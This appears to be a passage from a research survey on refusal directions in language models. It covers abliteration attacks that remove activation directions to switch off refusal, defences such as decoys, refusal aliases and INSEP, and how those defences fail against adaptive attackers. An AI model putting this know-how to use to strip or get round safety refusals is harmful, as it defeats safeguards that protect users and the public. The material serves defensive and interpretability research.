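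The formula describes small pushes. A refusal direction estimated in one context may also have little influence in another. The most effective directions for the same concept in different contexts usually had cosine similarities below 0.2.

### Direct evidence on refusal

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) made the comparison for refusal itself. Its main model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, passes information between tokens through a recurrent state instead of attention. A linear classifier on the model's activations separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of .99, even when the prompts were matched in wording and sentence structure. A classifier given only those surface features scored .54 on the matched prompts, so the first had evidently learned something about the requests themselves. Amplifying the first classifier's direction did not control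 refusal, but amplifying the difference in means did. When a detector triggered that amplification, the success rate of one jailbreak fell from 98% to 5%.

Bosco and Srinivasan's results also depended on where they estimated the direction. Each layer computes an output and adds it to a running total, which is the activation most studies record. Directions estimated from a layer's output controlled refusal, while those estimated from the running total made the model produce degenerate text. This is hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues, who found effective directions in the running total of 13 models. The tests differ, since Bosco and Srinivasan strengthened refusal on jailbreak prompts, but the conflict is a reason not to generalize from a single site.

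How clearly a layer separates harmful from harmless prompts is also a poor guide to whether an intervention there will work. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) groups activations into regions and replaces the harmful part of an activation with its harmless counterpart. At the layers with the clearest separation, this replacement made Gemma-2-2B comply with only 22% of 32 harmful prompts and Llama-3.1-8B with 16%. It worked better at other layers.

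### From detection to refusal

Recognizing a kind of request and refusing it are separate steps, and training has to connect them. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) calls this connection "routing" and studies it through political censorship in nine open models from five companies. The main probes used 24 questions on topics the Chinese government considers sensitive and 24 comparable questions on other topics.

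A linear classifier separated the two sets perfectly at every layer tested. This means little, because the same classifier also separated questions about food from questions about technology, and fit randomly shuffled labels just as well. That is expected with 48 prompts and about 4,000 coordinates. On held-out prompts, accuracy was 73% to 100% with the true labels and about 50% with shuffled labels, so the models did represent political sensitivity.

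The models differed in how often they refused the sensitive questions they detected. Yi-1.5-9B detected them but refused none in English and only about 6% in Chinese. Frank left Yi out of the main results because of data quality problems, so this case is only suggestive. GLM-Z1-9B provides firmer evidence. It answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English but refused several on the same topics in Chinese. Since the topics and the model's knowledge were the same, something about the language of the question changed the outcome.

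Frank also removed the political direction, estimated as a difference in means. Every model tested then stopped refusing the political questions, while removing a sentiment, formality or random direction changed the refusal rate by at most 8.3 percentage points. The political direction therefore both revealed the topic and controlled refusal. In Qwen3-8B it also carried facts, since 39% of replies after the removal described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. A change in behaviour after removing a direction therefore shows that the model uses that direction, but not that the direction represents only refusal.

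Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that activations can still cluster by harmfulness when a model accepts a harmful prompt, so representing harmfulness and refusing are separate steps in safety refusals too.

### Differences planted on purpose

Some defences add a difference between harmful and harmless prompts that is easy to find but has no role in refusal. The decoy defence of Muhamed and colleagues leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a much larger signal orthogonal to it, mainly on harmful prompts.

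Suppose the refusal signal contributes 1 unit to the difference in means, along a direction $r$, and the decoy contributes 10 units along a perpendicular direction $u$. The difference in means is then $r + 10u$, and its cosine with $r$ is about 0.10. Removing this direction takes away most of the decoy but only about 1% of the refusal signal.

Muhamed and colleagues prove a general version. Let $\sigma$ be the strength of the decoy, $\rho$ the size of everything else in the group difference, and $\rho_R$ the part of that remainder that lies in the refusal subspace. The overlap between the estimated direction and the refusal subspace, measured by the cosine, is at most

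$$\frac{\rho_R}{\sigma - \rho}$$

In the example the bound is 1/(10 − 1) ≈ 0.11, close to the true value. To protect against the removal of several directions, a defender needs several strong decoys. If the total strength is fixed at $B$, $k$ equal decoys each have strength $B/\sqrt{k}$, so protection against the simplest attack weakens.

A decoy's effectiveness depends on its direction, not just its size. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the standard attack succeeded 72% of the time against decoys in random perpendicular directions, but only 1.8% of the time against decoys in directions optimized against a simulated attack. Optimized decoys kept the success rate below 10% in all six model families in the main evaluation.

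Truong's refusal aliases replace the refusal signal itself with a random substitute, so the largest difference between the groups can point towards the substitute instead of the direction that the original model used. *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases* reports that the change raised refusal scores after an attack by 2.16 points on Llama-3.1-8B and reduced the damage from the attack by 14.70 points on Gemma-2-9B, with a greater loss of usefulness. Later evaluations found that decoys protect much less against attackers who adapt to them, and that aliases make some models' replies incoherent.

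Any method that ranks directions by how strongly the groups differ could mislead an auditor by returning a decoy, which separates the prompts but doesn't control refusal. LDA and SAVE, for example, could both correctly identify a difference between the distributions without finding what controls refusal.

### How many directions control refusal

Whether a direction that separates the prompts also controls refusal depends on the model and on what counts as a refusal. Arditi and colleagues found one direction that controlled refusal in each model they studied. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) takes the directions in which safety training changes a model's activations most and tests them on 100 new harmful prompts. Removing one direction eliminated nearly all refusals in a Gemma model, while in a Qwen and a Llama model this took about 20 directions each. Removing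 random subspaces of the same size did not have this effect.

In the Llama model, the size of a direction's contribution was a poor predictor of its influence on refusal. The model still refused 84% of the prompts when the researchers removed only the largest direction, 99% when they removed only the second largest, and 94% when they removed any one of the next three. The second direction therefore mattered less than the three ranked below it. The eigenvalues from SAVE also measure how much groups differ, so there is no reason to expect their order to match the order of influence.

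Refusals for different reasons also use different directions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) estimates one direction from questions a model declines for lack of knowledge and another from requests it declines for safety. Adding either direction generally increased refusals, strongly in Llama models but only slightly in Gemma models, and the choice of direction affected the reason the model gave. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B into one component for harmful requests and another for questions about the model itself. Removing either component mainly affected the corresponding kind of prompt.

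Some of these differences may have more to do with how a model refuses than whether it refuses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions for several categories of refusal by adding each at increasing strength. Every direction raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, along curves of similar shape. Directions for safety and content policy took effect at lower strengths than those for unclear requests or missing capabilities, but at high strength all the directions behaved almost identically.

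*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that even five-dimensional subspaces do not capture refusal in general contexts, such as under an instruction to refuse every request. The tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

The way a model learns to refuse may help to set the number. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, examined OLMo-2-1B using stable rank, which measures how evenly a matrix spreads over its directions. If $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the matrix's singular values (its strengths along successive perpendicular directions), then

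$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A matrix with strengths 3, 1, 1 and 1 uses four directions, but its stable rank is only 12/9 ≈ 1.3, because the first direction dominates. Labunets subtracted the average harmless activation from each harmful one and found stable ranks of about 1 to 3.

His explanation is that refusals tend to begin with the same word. Training to produce a given first token pushes the last layer's activation towards that token's output vector. If every refusal starts with "I", every harmful prompt gets nearly the same push. The stable rank of the matrix that records each training example's target first token is exactly 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 when all refusals start with the same token and 16 when 16 first tokens are equally common.

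To test this, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens for the refusals. He compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more first tokens had activations with a higher stable rank, and removing the difference in means eliminated fewer of their refusals.

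This makes varied openings easy to add to a defence, but the evidence comes from one small model, and Labunets did not test removing several directions at once. He considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence. Stable rank also depends on how large the activations are along each direction, not on whether those directions control refusal. It is low partly because every harmful prompt shares the gap between the averages. Matching the means would remove that gap, and stable rank would then describe only how harmful activations spread around the common average.

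### What one removal test can rule out

The INSEP result shows that a nearly perfect linear separator need not control refusal, but the defended model may still have a subspace that does. The model still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so its later computations must use some difference between them. Brugere and colleagues also conclude that refusal now depends on structure that removing the estimated direction leaves intact. They did not locate that structure, and they say INSEP makes attacks harder but do not claim that every attack must fail.

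The test covered one direction at a time in a model with one billion parameters, which makes it a weak test if the signal is redundant. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of three coordinates is positive, and each coordinate is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Removing any one coordinate leaves sums of 2 and −2, so every decision stays the same. Testing the three directions separately would therefore show no effect, although together they control refusal completely. In INSEP's main evaluation, the attack that removes several local directions was the most damaging on four of the eight models. Its average harm score was only .113, compared with .080 for removing the difference in means.

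If the model instead followed a three-way parity, refusing when $z_1z_2z_3$ is positive, removing any one axis would set the product to zero for every prompt and erase the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. The effect of steering would be easier to misread. Adding a large constant to $z_1$ would make the decision depend only on the sign of $z_2z_3$, so the model would refuse half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. The overall refusal rate in an even mix would stay at 50%, so refusal would have to be measured separately for each group to show that the axis controls it.

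No published study appears to have tested whether directions from SAVE or from third moments control refusal in INSEP or any other model with matched means. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* comes closest, but it tests subspaces in models whose means had not been matched. A test on matched models would also need its comparison with random subspaces of equal size, because removing enough directions of any kind damages a model.

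A negative result would also be uninformative if the direction were estimated from too little data. INSEP's measurements used 864 prompts per group, far fewer than were needed to compare covariances in the earlier example of unequal spread, so a SAVE direction estimated from them could be almost entirely sampling noise. If removing it left refusal unchanged, the direction SAVE would find with more data might still control refusal.
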